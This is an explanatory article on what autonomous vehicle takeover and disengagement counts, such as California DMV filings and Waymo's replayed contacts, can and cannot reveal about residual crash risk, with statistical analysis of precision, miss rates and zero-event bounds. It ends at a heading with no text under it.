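# What takeover counts from autonomous vehicle road tests can show about safety

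## What is counted when a human takes over a test vehicle?

Companies test autonomous vehicles on public roads with a person in the driver's seat who watches the road and takes control when something goes wrong or seems about to. The companies log these takeovers. California required them to report the number each year, along with the miles driven, from 2014 until the state replaced the requirement in 2026. Dividing the miles by the number of takeovers gives "miles per disengagement", which journalists, campaigners and the companies have used to measure how well a vehicle drives.

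### The system, the safety driver and the takeover

The technology being tested is an automated driving system, which the engineering body SAE International defines as hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, even if only under stated conditions, such as within one city. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, uses this definition. SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and only Levels 3, 4 and 5 qualify. A car that steers and brakes for itself but relies on its driver to watch the road does not qualify.

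A safety driver, called an "autonomous vehicle test driver" in California's regulations, is the trained person who supervises a test vehicle and takes over when needed. Here, a takeover is any event in which a human takes control from the automated driving system, whoever or whatever prompted it.

Some takeovers start when the software detects a problem in its own operation, such as a failed sensor or a position that does not match its map, and hands control back to the human. Others start when the safety driver acts without a prompt. Khan and colleagues list the usual reasons: a situation that needs urgent attention, the driver's caution or preference, courtesy to other road users, and limitations or errors in the software. Taking the wheel to let another motorist merge is therefore a takeover, as is braking for a pedestrian that the software missed.

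### California's definition

California's first rules for testing autonomous vehicles took effect on 16 September 2014 (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.00*, history note). They required reports of disengagements, a narrower category than takeovers.

In the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode either when a failure of the autonomous technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" that the test driver disengage and take immediate manual control. For vehicles with nobody at the wheel, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) chose this wording so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement". Waymo, Alphabet's autonomous vehicle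 company, quoted the DMV's remark in its own filing, and WonderHowTo reprinted the quotation in *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*.

The vehicle's log shows whether the software detected a failure, which is one part of the definition. The other part, whether safety *required* a takeover, depends on what the vehicle would have done next, which nobody observed because the driver had already taken the wheel. Someone at the company had to judge this afterwards, and the regulation supplied no test, so companies set their own. Khan and colleagues report that each testing entity had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. They give the example of Waymo, which simulated what would have happened without the intervention and disregarded the cases in which nothing bad would have followed. A company that reported every takeover its drivers made out of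 doubt would show a much higher count with an identical vehicle.

### What companies filed, and what they left out

Each report was due on 1 January and covered the twelve months to 30 November. A new permit holder's first report ran from the date of the permit to 30 November of the following year, so it could cover nearly two years. The California Code of Regulations required the company to state:

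- whether the vehicle could operate without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
- the type of location (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility)
- who or what initiated the disengagement: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger
- the facts that caused it, including weather, road surface, traffic, construction and any collision, in language a non-technical person could follow
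- the miles that each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads, month by month.

The DMV first published who or what initiated each disengagement with the filings for 2020, as The Robot Report noted at the time. The regulation did not require companies to estimate how likely a crash would have been without the takeover. Companies also did not have to include in this annual report dangerous moments when neither the driver nor the software reacted.

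The filings leave out a good deal of driving. They exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and any system below SAE Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The resulting gap can be large. Tesla, for example, holds a California permit for testing with a safety driver, but CBT News reports that it has declared no autonomous test miles in the state since 2019, and only 562 since 2016.

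Operation under a deployment permit was also exempt. The state's regulations define deployment to include carrying passengers or goods for a fee and, more generally, making the vehicles commercially available outside a testing program. When a company moved from testing to paid service, the disengagement record therefore excluded the miles driven in that service, so it had the least information about the vehicles that companies trusted enough to sell rides in.

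### Miles and rates

The California DMV announced that permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the state between December 2024 and November 2025. Two years earlier, the total was 9,068,861 miles, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). It then fell by about half, to 4,498,066, in the year to November 2024.

For that middle year, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (California DMV, 2025) reports 3,945,171 test miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without. About one test mile in eight had no safety driver who could have taken over, so dividing a statewide count of disengagements by total statewide miles mixes two kinds of driving.

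Rates for individual companies differ enormously. Consumer Watchdog (2026), in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, an advocacy group's press release, took these figures from the latest data:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

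Zoox drove about 94 times as many miles per disengagement as Nuro, though its figure is based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement for Zoox and about 570 to 735 for Nuro. Chance cannot account for a gap that large. Differences between the vehicles might, but so might differences in the roads they drove or in what each company chose to report. The DMV says it does not intend the reports for comparing companies.

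### What the filings contain

Khan and colleagues produced the most detailed official reading of the filings, examining all the disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 to sort their causes. There were 8,216 reports in 2022 and 6,562 in 2023.

Human drivers initiated most disengagements, with 7,279 in 2022 (89 percent) and 5,495 in 2023 (84 percent), for an average of 86 percent. The automated driving systems initiated 937 and 1,087. (The two counts for 2023 add up to 20 more than the stated total, which is too small a difference to affect the conclusion.) In many of the human cases, drivers were being cautious because their employers had told them to disengage if they had any doubt. The count is therefore mostly a record of drivers' decisions, which depend on their instructions, training and temperament as well as the vehicle's behavior. A company can change the count by changing its instructions.

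The regulation requires a written description that a non-technical person could follow, but only 238 of the 2022 reports and 304 of the 2023 reports had distinct descriptions, about 4 percent over the two years. In the rest, companies repeated the same phrases, sometimes hundreds of times. Safety drivers wrote the descriptions from prompts that their companies supplied, and these prompts differed between companies and from one year to the next.

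From the distinct descriptions the researchers built a typology of seven categories and 38 more specific attributes. Six of the categories follow the functions of an automated driving system:

- localization, or working out where the vehicle is (9 percent of reports with a known cause)
- perception of objects, lanes and signals (17 percent)
- prediction of what other road users will do (24 percent)
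- planning a path (21 percent)
- control, the execution of that path (11 percent)
- system faults in hardware or software (17 percent).

The seventh, which covers causes outside the system such as another driver's illegal maneuver, accounted for 1 percent. Khan and colleagues say the attributes generally describe functional insufficiencies, meaning things the system did not do well enough, rather than root causes.

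Prediction is the largest category under the national government's typology because one company, Apple, filed a very large number of reports with descriptions of that type. The category's lead therefore deserves less weight than it might seem to. Apple submitted 5,982 of the 2022 reports (73 percent) and 3,194 of the 2023 reports (49 percent). The study puts a quarter of Apple's 2022 reports and 60 percent of its 2023 reports in the prediction category. Together, these make up roughly 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports from all companies.

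Disengagements in the early years were also concentrated in a few companies. Khan and colleagues summarize an earlier analysis that found 159,840 disengagements in 3,669,472 miles from September 2014 to November 2018, or about one every 23 miles. About 147,000 of them came from two companies, which had described every human-initiated case only as "operator takeover". The analysts excluded those, along with planned tests and cases whose cause or initiator they could not determine. Humans had initiated 75 percent of the remaining 5,731.

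Some disengagements also occur when the system is working as it should. Khan and colleagues review another study, which covered more than 2,500 reports from 2021. It attributed 69 percent of disengagements to functional insufficiencies and 14 percent to outright faults, with 9 percent unclear. In the remaining 8 percent, the software correctly triggered the disengagement and no hazardous situation followed. If a company's software became better at detecting situations it can't handle, disengagements of this last kind could increase and the company's disengagement rate could worsen, even as its vehicles became less dangerous.

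### Residual risk

Residual risk here means the expected rate of crashes or injuries if the tested vehicle drove the same roads without supervision. This is the risk that matters to other road users. It applies only to the roads where the vehicle was tested, so the residual risk of a vehicle tested on quiet suburban streets doesn't measure its risk in a dense city center.

Safety engineers use the term "residual risk" differently, to mean the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. This meaning is associated with standards such as ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. During a road test the safety driver is one of the protective measures, so the engineers' residual risk can be the risk that remains with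 the driver's help, whereas here the term means the risk without the driver.

Suppose a test vehicle gets into a situation that would end in a crash once every 10,000 miles, and the safety driver prevents 99 of every 100 such crashes. The vehicle would crash once per million miles with the driver aboard, and a hundred times as often without the driver. A vehicle can therefore have a clean crash record in supervised testing even if it would be very dangerous alone, which is why people have turned to takeovers for information that crashes during testing cannot provide.

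### The claim

The usual inference is that fewer takeovers per mile mean a safer vehicle. WonderHowTo made a strong version of this inference from the 2016 filings, reasoning that safety-critical disengagements must be fewer than the total and that Waymo could therefore be "closing in on being as safe as an average human driver". Insurance Journal (2018) more modestly called the metric one way to measure the reliability of any self-driving system. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (Robohub, 2019) found that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers "suggesting real capability", but also called disengagements a messy statistic.

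Waymo and Cruise have promoted their disengagement figures but also criticized the reports. Waymo publicized an improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in the filings that Robohub discussed. Cruise announced in a blog post that it had averaged 28,520 miles per reportable disengagement in 2020, and more than 60,000 in the second half of that year. The Robot Report, which quoted the post, noted that most companies in the field, including Waymo and Cruise, had called the disengagement reports misleading. Claims Journal (2020) recorded similar doubts among industry leaders, academics and automotive analysts, who pointed out that companies test under different conditions.

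Some still make the claim despite those doubts. In February 2026, Consumer Watchdog cited Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement as a reason to keep Nuro's vehicles out of Uber's planned robotaxi service. The group's spokesman called it frightening that the vehicles might be deployed after "such unsuccessful results."

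## What else must be known before a takeover count reveals risk?

Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement, the figure that alarmed Consumer Watchdog, comes to about 1,550 disengagements per million miles. That rate could come from a vehicle that gets into danger 1,500 times in a million miles, or from one that gets into danger twice but has a nervous safety driver who often takes over unnecessarily. An analyst needs to know how many of the takeovers were responses to real danger, and how many dangers passed without a takeover.

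### Four kinds of moment

During a road test, a vehicle is in an unsafe state when the probability of a crash without intervention reaches a threshold that the analyst chooses. A lower threshold makes more situations count as unsafe. The safety driver and the vehicle's self-monitoring software together act as a classifier, sorting moments into those that need a takeover and those that don't. They can err by taking over when the vehicle is not in an unsafe state or by failing to take over when it is.

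Per million miles, let u be the number of unsafe states, f the number of needless takeovers, and t the number of all takeovers. Let s be the share of unsafe states that the driver or the software catches in time, so the miss rate is 1 − s.

| Per million miles | Takeover | No takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe state | su | (1 − s)u | u |
| Safe state | f | all other moments | |
| Total | t | | |

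The vehicle's log supplies t and nothing else in the table. Three formulas connect it to the rest, where p is precision, the share of takeovers that answered a real unsafe state:

t = su + f

p = su / t

u = pt / s

The first is a single equation with three unknowns, so t alone fixes none of u, s and f. Any value of u, from zero upward, fits any value of t. If somebody works out the precision, the count splits into pt real cases and (1 − p)t needless ones. That settles f and the product su, but u and s remain tangled together, because few unsafe states with an alert driver produce the same product as many unsafe states with an inattentive one. (The formulas assume that no takeover comes too late to help. A late takeover appears in the log but counts as a miss.)

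*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes cases that fall in the two error cells. Some needless takeovers happen because the driver is cautious, and others because the ride is uncomfortable. The missed cases include dangerous situations that neither the driver nor the vehicle recognized and that ended harmlessly by luck. The paper concludes that it is wrong, and potentially dangerous, to interpret disengagements per mile as an indicator of safety. The algebra supports this conclusion for the rate alone, but the rate could still become informative if p and s were known.

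### One count, many risks

Suppose a company logs 100 takeovers per million miles and finds that 5 percent of them answered a real unsafe state. If the driver and software catch 95 percent of unsafe states, u is 0.05 × 100 / 0.95, or about 5.3 per million miles. If they catch half, u is 10. Other assumptions spread the answer much further:

| Precision | u if s = 0.95 | u if s = 0.5 | u if s = 0.2 |
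|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 percent | 5.3 | 10 | 25 |
| 50 percent | 53 | 100 | 250 |

All nine vehicles in the table have the same takeover count, yet the worst gets into unsafe states more than 200 times as often as the best. The values of p and s are only illustrative. A given percentage error in p or s changes u about as much as the same percentage error in t would. Companies know t almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty about u comes from p and s, which the log doesn't record.

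Precision alone gives a lower bound on u but no upper bound. Since s cannot exceed 1, u is at least pt, which is 5 in the example. Replaying takeovers in simulation, as Waymo does, can help estimate p but not s, because nobody flagged the missed moments for replay.

Even after a million miles, the floor is uncertain because it rests on only five events. If unsafe states occur independently at a constant rate, a count of five has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.7. The relevant sample is the five takeovers that involved unsafe states, not all hundred.

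Low precision also weakens the link between improvements in the vehicle and changes in the count. In the example, 95 of the 100 takeovers are needless. If engineers eliminated every unsafe state and the driver's habits stayed the same, the count would fall only from 100 to 95. A new instruction to safety drivers could easily change the count by more than that.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

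Precision of 5 percent sounds like poor judgment on the driver's part. It is close to the opposite, because unsafe states are so rare.

A million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 40,000 hours, or 144 million seconds. Suppose 10 of those seconds are unsafe, and a good software monitor classifies each second separately. It flags 99 percent of the unsafe seconds (its recall, another name for s) and correctly passes 99.9 percent of the safe ones (its specificity). The monitor will catch about 10 unsafe seconds, but it will also raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 safe seconds. That makes about 144,000 false alarms, or one every 17 minutes, so roughly one alarm in 14,500 is real.

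Overall accuracy, the share of seconds that a monitor classifies correctly, does not show this. A useless monitor that labels every second "safe" is wrong in only 10 of 144 million seconds, which makes it 99.999993 percent accurate, compared with 99.9 percent for the good monitor.

The general relationship is Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, here the share of moments that are unsafe, and q is the specificity, then

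p = sb / [sb + (1 − q)(1 − b)].

When the base rate b is much smaller than the false-alarm rate 1 − q, precision is approximately sb / (1 − q), so it falls in proportion to b. For half its alarms to be real, the monitor in the example could raise only one false alarm in about 4,000 hours of driving.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) found in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even when a system that warns human drivers of collisions is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, the probability of a collision given an alarm can be low, because collisions are so rare. Developers who train software to recognize dangerous situations face the same imbalance. Liu and Feng (2024) report in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that ordinary cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one in perception tasks, while existing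 methods for rebalancing training data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. (The ratio in the example is about 14 million to one.) They add that the problem gets worse as vehicles become safer, because safer vehicles produce fewer of the events the software has to learn from.

The safety driver with 100 takeovers, 95 of them needless, made one needless takeover in about 420 hours over the 144 million seconds, a specificity of 99.99993 percent. No employer could reasonably complain about that record, even though 19 of every 20 takeovers were unnecessary. A driver could raise the precision by waiting for clearer evidence of danger, but would then catch fewer unsafe states in time. Khan and colleagues found that many companies tell their drivers to disengage at any doubt, which lowers both the miss rate and the precision. That policy is sensible during a test, but it makes the takeover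 count harder to interpret.

The figure for specificity depends on the length of the time window. With ten-second windows instead of one-second windows, a specificity of 99.9 percent would give 14,400 false alarms rather than 144,000. The window length also changes the count in the fourth cell of the table, the moments when nothing was wrong and nobody acted. Hancock, in *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?*, argues that crash rates mean little unless researchers also know how many collisions did not happen, and that such non-events are extremely difficult to count. He is right that they are difficult to count, but estimating residual risk does not require counting them. A rate per mile is enough, provided the miles are the ones on which the vehicle would drive alone.

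### When a miss leaves no trace

How much the miss rate matters depends on what happens after a miss. Suppose first that every missed unsafe state ends in a crash. Then nothing stays hidden, and

u = supervised crashes + prevented crashes.

If takeovers prevented five crashes in a million miles and one crash happened anyway, there were six unsafe states (u = 6) and the driver caught five-sixths of them. A company could measure its drivers' miss rate by counting its own crashes.

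Real misses often end without a crash. The vehicle may drift toward a lane that happens to be empty, or a pedestrian may see it coming and step back. Let h be the probability that an unsafe state ends in a crash if neither the driver nor the software steps in. The vehicle's residual risk is hu. With the driver aboard, the crash rate is h(1 − s)u, and the remaining misses, (1 − h)(1 − s)u, leave no record.

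Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the supervised rate similarly. They say the observed failure rate includes the product of the rate at which the automation fails and the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with those failures. They also warn that the supervisor's failure rate changes with the automation's, so a value of s measured on one version of a vehicle may not hold for the next.

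With 100 takeovers per million miles, a precision of 5 percent and h = 0.1, the two drivers from the earlier example compare as follows:

| Per million miles | s = 0.95 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | 5.3 | 10 |
| Caught | 5 | 5 |
| Missed, no crash | 0.24 | 4.5 |
| Missed, crash | 0.026 | 0.5 |
| Crashes if nobody supervised | 0.53 | 1 |

The two columns have identical takeover logs, but their residual risk differs by a factor of almost two. The only visible sign of this difference is the crash rate, which is 0.5 per million miles in one column and 0.026 in the other.

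Some algebra suggests a way around the miss rate. Every crash that an unsupervised vehicle would have had either still happens with the driver aboard or does not happen because somebody took over. If c is the crash rate with the driver aboard, then

hu = c + hpt,

and s has dropped out. An analyst who knows the supervised crash rate, the precision of the takeovers and the chance that each real one would have ended in a crash can add up the residual risk without ever asking how attentive the driver was.

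The least reliable input is c, because crashes are rare. If a safety driver who misses half of unsafe states has an expected 0.5 crashes in a million miles, the chance of seeing none is 61 percent, while for a driver who misses one in 20, the expected number is 0.026 and the chance is 97 percent. A million miles without a crash is the most likely result for either driver, so it does little to distinguish them. A company can drive until it has enough crashes to measure c, which defeats much of the purpose of having a safety driver, or it can estimate s by other means and calculate the residual risk as hpt / s.

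Unlike the sum c + hpt, the formula hpt / s assumes that missed unsafe states are no more likely to end in a crash than caught ones would have been without a takeover. This is doubtful, because a situation that develops in half a second is harder to catch than one that builds up over ten seconds, and probably more likely to end in a crash. If so, hpt / s is too low.

### What zero crashes can establish

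A test program with no crashes still gives some information about c. Suppose a crash has the same small probability r in every mile, independently of what happened in other miles. The probability of driving n miles without a crash is then (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the largest r that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, so

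r ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30, to surgeons whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, the 95 percent means that if the true rate were higher than 3 / n, a clean record would have had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below 3 / n. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post on the statistics of accident-free driving, states that the calculation also requires the vehicle and the way people use it to stay the same throughout. Test vehicles rarely meet this condition because companies update the software during testing.

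A million crash-free miles with a safety driver therefore puts an upper limit of about three crashes per million miles on c. The limit applies to the vehicle and driver together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance product, whose safety depends both on the software's driving and on the human's ability to monitor it and step in. To get from the pair to the vehicle alone, divide by the miss rate:

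hu ≤ 3 / [n(1 − s)], with n in millions of miles.

If the driver catches half of all unsafe states, the limit on residual risk is 6 crashes per million miles. If the driver catches 99 percent, it is 300. The better the safety driver, the less a clean crash record reveals about the vehicle. (This again assumes that h is the same for missed and caught states.)

Takeovers can make up for some of this weakness. If a vehicle would crash 300 times per million miles on its own, an excellent driver would prevent about 297 of those crashes, and someone examining the log should notice the takeovers. By the earlier sum, a crash-free record limits residual risk to about 3 / n + hpt. In the running example, where hpt is 0.5, the limit is 3.5 crashes per million miles after the first million miles and 0.8 after ten million. Takeovers can therefore show risk that crashes don't, once someone has established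 which takeovers were necessary and how each situation would have ended without one.

The rule needs a correction when observers can miss the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from "zero events detected". If observers catch only a share s of unsafe states, the probability of catching none in n miles is (1 − sr)ⁿ, where r is now the chance of an unsafe state per mile, and the upper limit on r becomes 3 / (sn). For a company that finds no necessary takeover in a million miles, that limit is three unsafe states per million miles if its drivers miss nothing and six if they miss half.

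Upper limits are also poor inputs to further calculations. Suppose two vehicles have clean records, one over a million miles and the other over three million. The rule gives limits of three crashes and one crash per million miles. The first limit is higher because that vehicle has driven less, and the records don't show that it is three times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent implies, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that deliberately cautious limits may backfire in later predictions and decisions. If an analyst multiplies the highest plausible h by the highest plausible p and adds the highest plausible c, the result is not a 95 percent limit.

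### A theorem about the supervised pair

Some researchers have tried to derive the risk of supervised driving from the supervisor's error rates. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train a driving program in a simulator while a person sits with hands on a steering wheel. At each time step the program proposes an action. The person lets it through or takes over, and the program learns from the takeovers. The paper includes a theorem that limits how often the pair gets into unsafe states:

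V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

Here V is the expected number of unsafe states from the start of a drive onward, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, controls how quickly their weight falls. The human's own error rate ε is the highest chance, across all situations, that the human chooses an unsafe action. κ is the rate at which the human fails to intervene when the program chooses an unsafe action. K, the human's tolerance, measures how large a range of actions the human would let through.

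The proof starts from a human driving alone, who gets into at most ε / (1 − γ) unsafe states on this discounted scale. It then adds the extra risk from letting the program drive. This risk is zero at steps where the human takes over, because the human is then driving as before. When the human lets the program act, the action can go wrong at once, which κ covers, or lead to a position from which even the human would later err, which the term with K covers. With γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies everything by 100. A κ of one in 1,000 therefore adds 0.1 expected unsafe states to the limit.

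The theorem has the right ingredients, but its proof has gaps. The last line has ε² in the term with K, but the line before it has ε, and nothing justifies the change. Since ε is small, squaring it makes the limit look much tighter than the argument supports.

The definition of κ matters more for road testing. It is described as a miss rate, but the formula measures the share of all possible actions that are unsafe and that the human would let through, however often the program chooses them. The proof then drops the program's probabilities from the calculation. That step is valid only if the program spreads its choices widely enough, and training narrows them. Suppose the human overlooks danger in 1 percent of possible actions, so that κ is 0.01. A program that has settled on one of those actions fails at every step, and the human never reacts. Weighting actions by how often the program takes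 them could repair the definition, but κ would then be the rate of missed unsafe actions per step, the counterpart of (1 − s)u. Calculating it would require the base rate of unsafe states, which the takeover count doesn't provide.

The limits on both error rates must also hold "for all states", so the theorem does not cover most of what worries people about safety drivers. The miss rate has no fixed limit below 1 when a driver grows tired, stops watching because nothing has gone wrong for a week, or cannot see a hazard from the driver's seat. The theorem also assumes that the human reacts to an unsafe action at the step when the program proposes it, but Li and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that real takeovers lag behind the faulty action. When they trained a version with a flat penalty for every takeover, the program learned not to move from its starting position. They suggest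 that badly timed takeovers had penalized correct driving.

Above all, V describes the program and the human together. The theorem does not limit what the program does alone, and the paper's experiments show how much worse a program can perform without supervision. Li and colleagues compared their method with an older one, HG-DAgger, which also learns from human takeovers. Under supervision, the new method had about 30 safety violations in all of training and HG-DAgger had 38. Tested without the human, the program trained by the new method averaged 0.79 violations per drive and reached its destination 83 percent of the time. The program trained by HG-DAgger averaged 2.38 violations and reached its destination 4 percent of the time. These were simulated drives with one human subject per experiment, and HG-DAgger had only a single run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, someone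 who saw only the supervised totals would have had almost no warning of the difference.

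## How many takeovers prevented a crash?

Residual risk is the supervised crash rate plus the rate of crashes that takeovers prevent. Counting the prevented crashes requires working out what would have happened without each takeover. Developers do this with counterfactual simulation, in which they take the log of a real takeover, remove the human's intervention and let the vehicle's software keep driving in a simulator.

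### How a replay works

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo replays a takeover:

1. Engineers load the vehicle's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with what its sensors recorded.
2. The driving software continues from that moment for a few seconds, steering and braking as it would have on the road.
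3. The engineers compare the simulated path with the paths that other road users really took. If the paths never overlap, they record no contact.
4. If the paths overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded path with the output of a model of how people react to an impending collision.
5. They check for contact again. If it remains, they estimate its severity from what the vehicle hit or what hit it, the impact speed and the angle.

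Without the model in step 4, the replays would contain collisions that no real motorist would have had. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the car behind never has to brake. In the replay, the test vehicle slows down, and the car behind follows its recorded path and drives through it instead of braking as a real driver would. Waymo's model therefore makes the following car brake or swerve after a delay, using settings the company calibrated on human crashes and near-crashes.

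The number of simulated contacts also depends on the software version used. Waymo replayed each takeover with the version that was running in the vehicle at the time. A newer version would probably have produced fewer contacts, but engineers had already used those takeovers to improve it, so the result would have overstated the vehicle's safety.

### Google's 13 contacts

The first published counts came from Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in December 2016. Google reported 341 takeovers to California for September 2014 to November 2015. Chris Urmson, the project's engineering head, wrote that in 13 cases the vehicle would have hit something if the safety driver had not intervened. He added that two of the 13 involved traffic cones and three resulted from another driver's recklessness (quoted in Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved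 problem of robocars*, 2016).

Thirteen out of 341 is 3.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 6 percent. But most of the 341 takeovers began when the software detected a fault, while drivers started all 13 of Urmson's. In its next filing, Waymo (2016) reported 424,331 miles for the earlier period, with 0.64 takeovers per thousand miles for detected failures and 0.16 for drivers' decisions. Allowing for rounding, drivers started 68 to 70 of the takeovers. With 69, the share that prevented a contact is 19 percent, with a confidence interval of about 11 to 30 percent.

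Neither percentage measures the share of all takeovers that prevented a crash. The 3.8 percent figure is correct only if no handover started by the software prevented one, but Waymo describes simulating only the takeovers that drivers started. A broken wire between the main and backup computers, one of the faults that triggered a handover, might well have led to a crash with nobody at the wheel. The 19 percent figure leaves out routine takeovers, which the regulation did not require companies to report and which Waymo put at "many thousands" a year. If there were 5,000 takeovers of every kind in the period, the 13 contacts would be about 0.26 percent of them.

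The number of prevented contacts per mile avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the takeover count. Thirteen contacts in 424,331 miles is about 31 per million miles, or one every 32,600 miles. With only 13 events, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 16 to 52 per million. Still, an analyst estimating this vehicle's residual risk can use the rate directly, without deciding which takeovers belong in the denominator. That decision matters when applying the percentage to another takeover count.

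The share of takeovers that prevented a contact in one Waymo filing can be badly wrong for the next. In its next filing, Waymo reported 124 takeovers in 635,868 miles and described its simulator again, but the body of the report gives no count of simulated contacts. Drivers started about 81 of the takeovers. If 19 percent of those had again prevented a contact, there would have been about 15, or 12 percent of all reported takeovers. The share would have tripled from 3.8 percent only because the software handed over less often.

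### Waymo's 47 contacts

Schwall and colleagues published a fuller account four years later. It covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. It includes every contact, however slight, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary vehicle.

Twenty contacts happened, and another 27 would have happened in simulation if the safety driver had not taken over. In two of the 20, the driver had already taken over and the replay showed that the impact would otherwise have been somewhat worse. Schwall and colleagues classify these two by their simulated outcome, which gives the split in the table:

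| Severity | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Possible injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Possible injury, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 47 |

"Possible injury" here means at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury or worse.

The safety drivers prevented 27 of 47 contacts, or 57 percent. It is tempting to read this as the share s of unsafe states that they caught. In the notation used earlier, prevented contacts come to hsu and actual ones to h(1 − s)u, so

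prevented / (prevented + actual) = hsu / [hsu + h(1 − s)u] = s.

The equation holds only if the driver could have prevented every contact by taking over, and if h is the same for caught and missed states. Waymo's data don't meet the first condition. In 14 of the 18 contacts that the table lists as actual, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo vehicle, and in eight of those the Waymo vehicle had stopped. A safety driver waiting at a red light can do very little about a car coming up from behind. One of the 14 happened with nobody in the driver's seat. Excluding all 14, plus the contact in which a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary vehicle, leaves five of the original 20 and raises the share to 27 of 32, or 84 percent. Another analyst could reasonably exclude different contacts, so the catch rate would depend on that judgment and on a handful of events.

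Takeovers worked much better against collisions at intersections. Of the 15 contacts between crossing or turning vehicles, safety drivers prevented at least 12. In most of the 15, another road user failed to yield. In four, a car tried to pass on the right as the Waymo vehicle slowed to turn right with its signal on.

Schwall and colleagues stress that other people's errors or traffic violations contributed to nearly all 47 events, including the eight most severe. Those errors and violations are relevant to blame, but they didn't make the crashes unavoidable, since a human in the Waymo vehicle avoided 27 of them. These humans differed from average motorists, however, because Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, and left them nothing to do except watch, as Schwall and colleagues point out.

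The same data give a direct estimate of residual risk. With safety drivers aboard, there were 19 actual contacts and 27 prevented ones, or about 7.5 per million miles. Two of the actual contacts and five of the prevented ones were severe enough to deploy an airbag, or about 1.1 per million miles. Counting only the two actual contacts would give a rate of 0.3. With only seven events, the margin of error is wide (roughly 0.5 to 2.4 per million), but prevented crashes make up most of the estimate.

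Waymo's cars had one contact in 65,000 driverless miles. The estimated rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles would give about half a contact over that distance, so the result is consistent with the estimate. This is weak evidence, because a distance this short was unlikely to show a conflict, and the software changed between the two periods.

The data show almost nothing about severe injuries. Zero events in 6.1 million miles is compatible, by the rule of three, with a rate of up to about 0.5 per million miles. The most serious contact in the set, a simulated one with a car turning left across the Waymo vehicle's path, fell just short of the severe category. A slightly higher simulated impact speed might have changed the count from zero to one.

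### How far to trust the simulator

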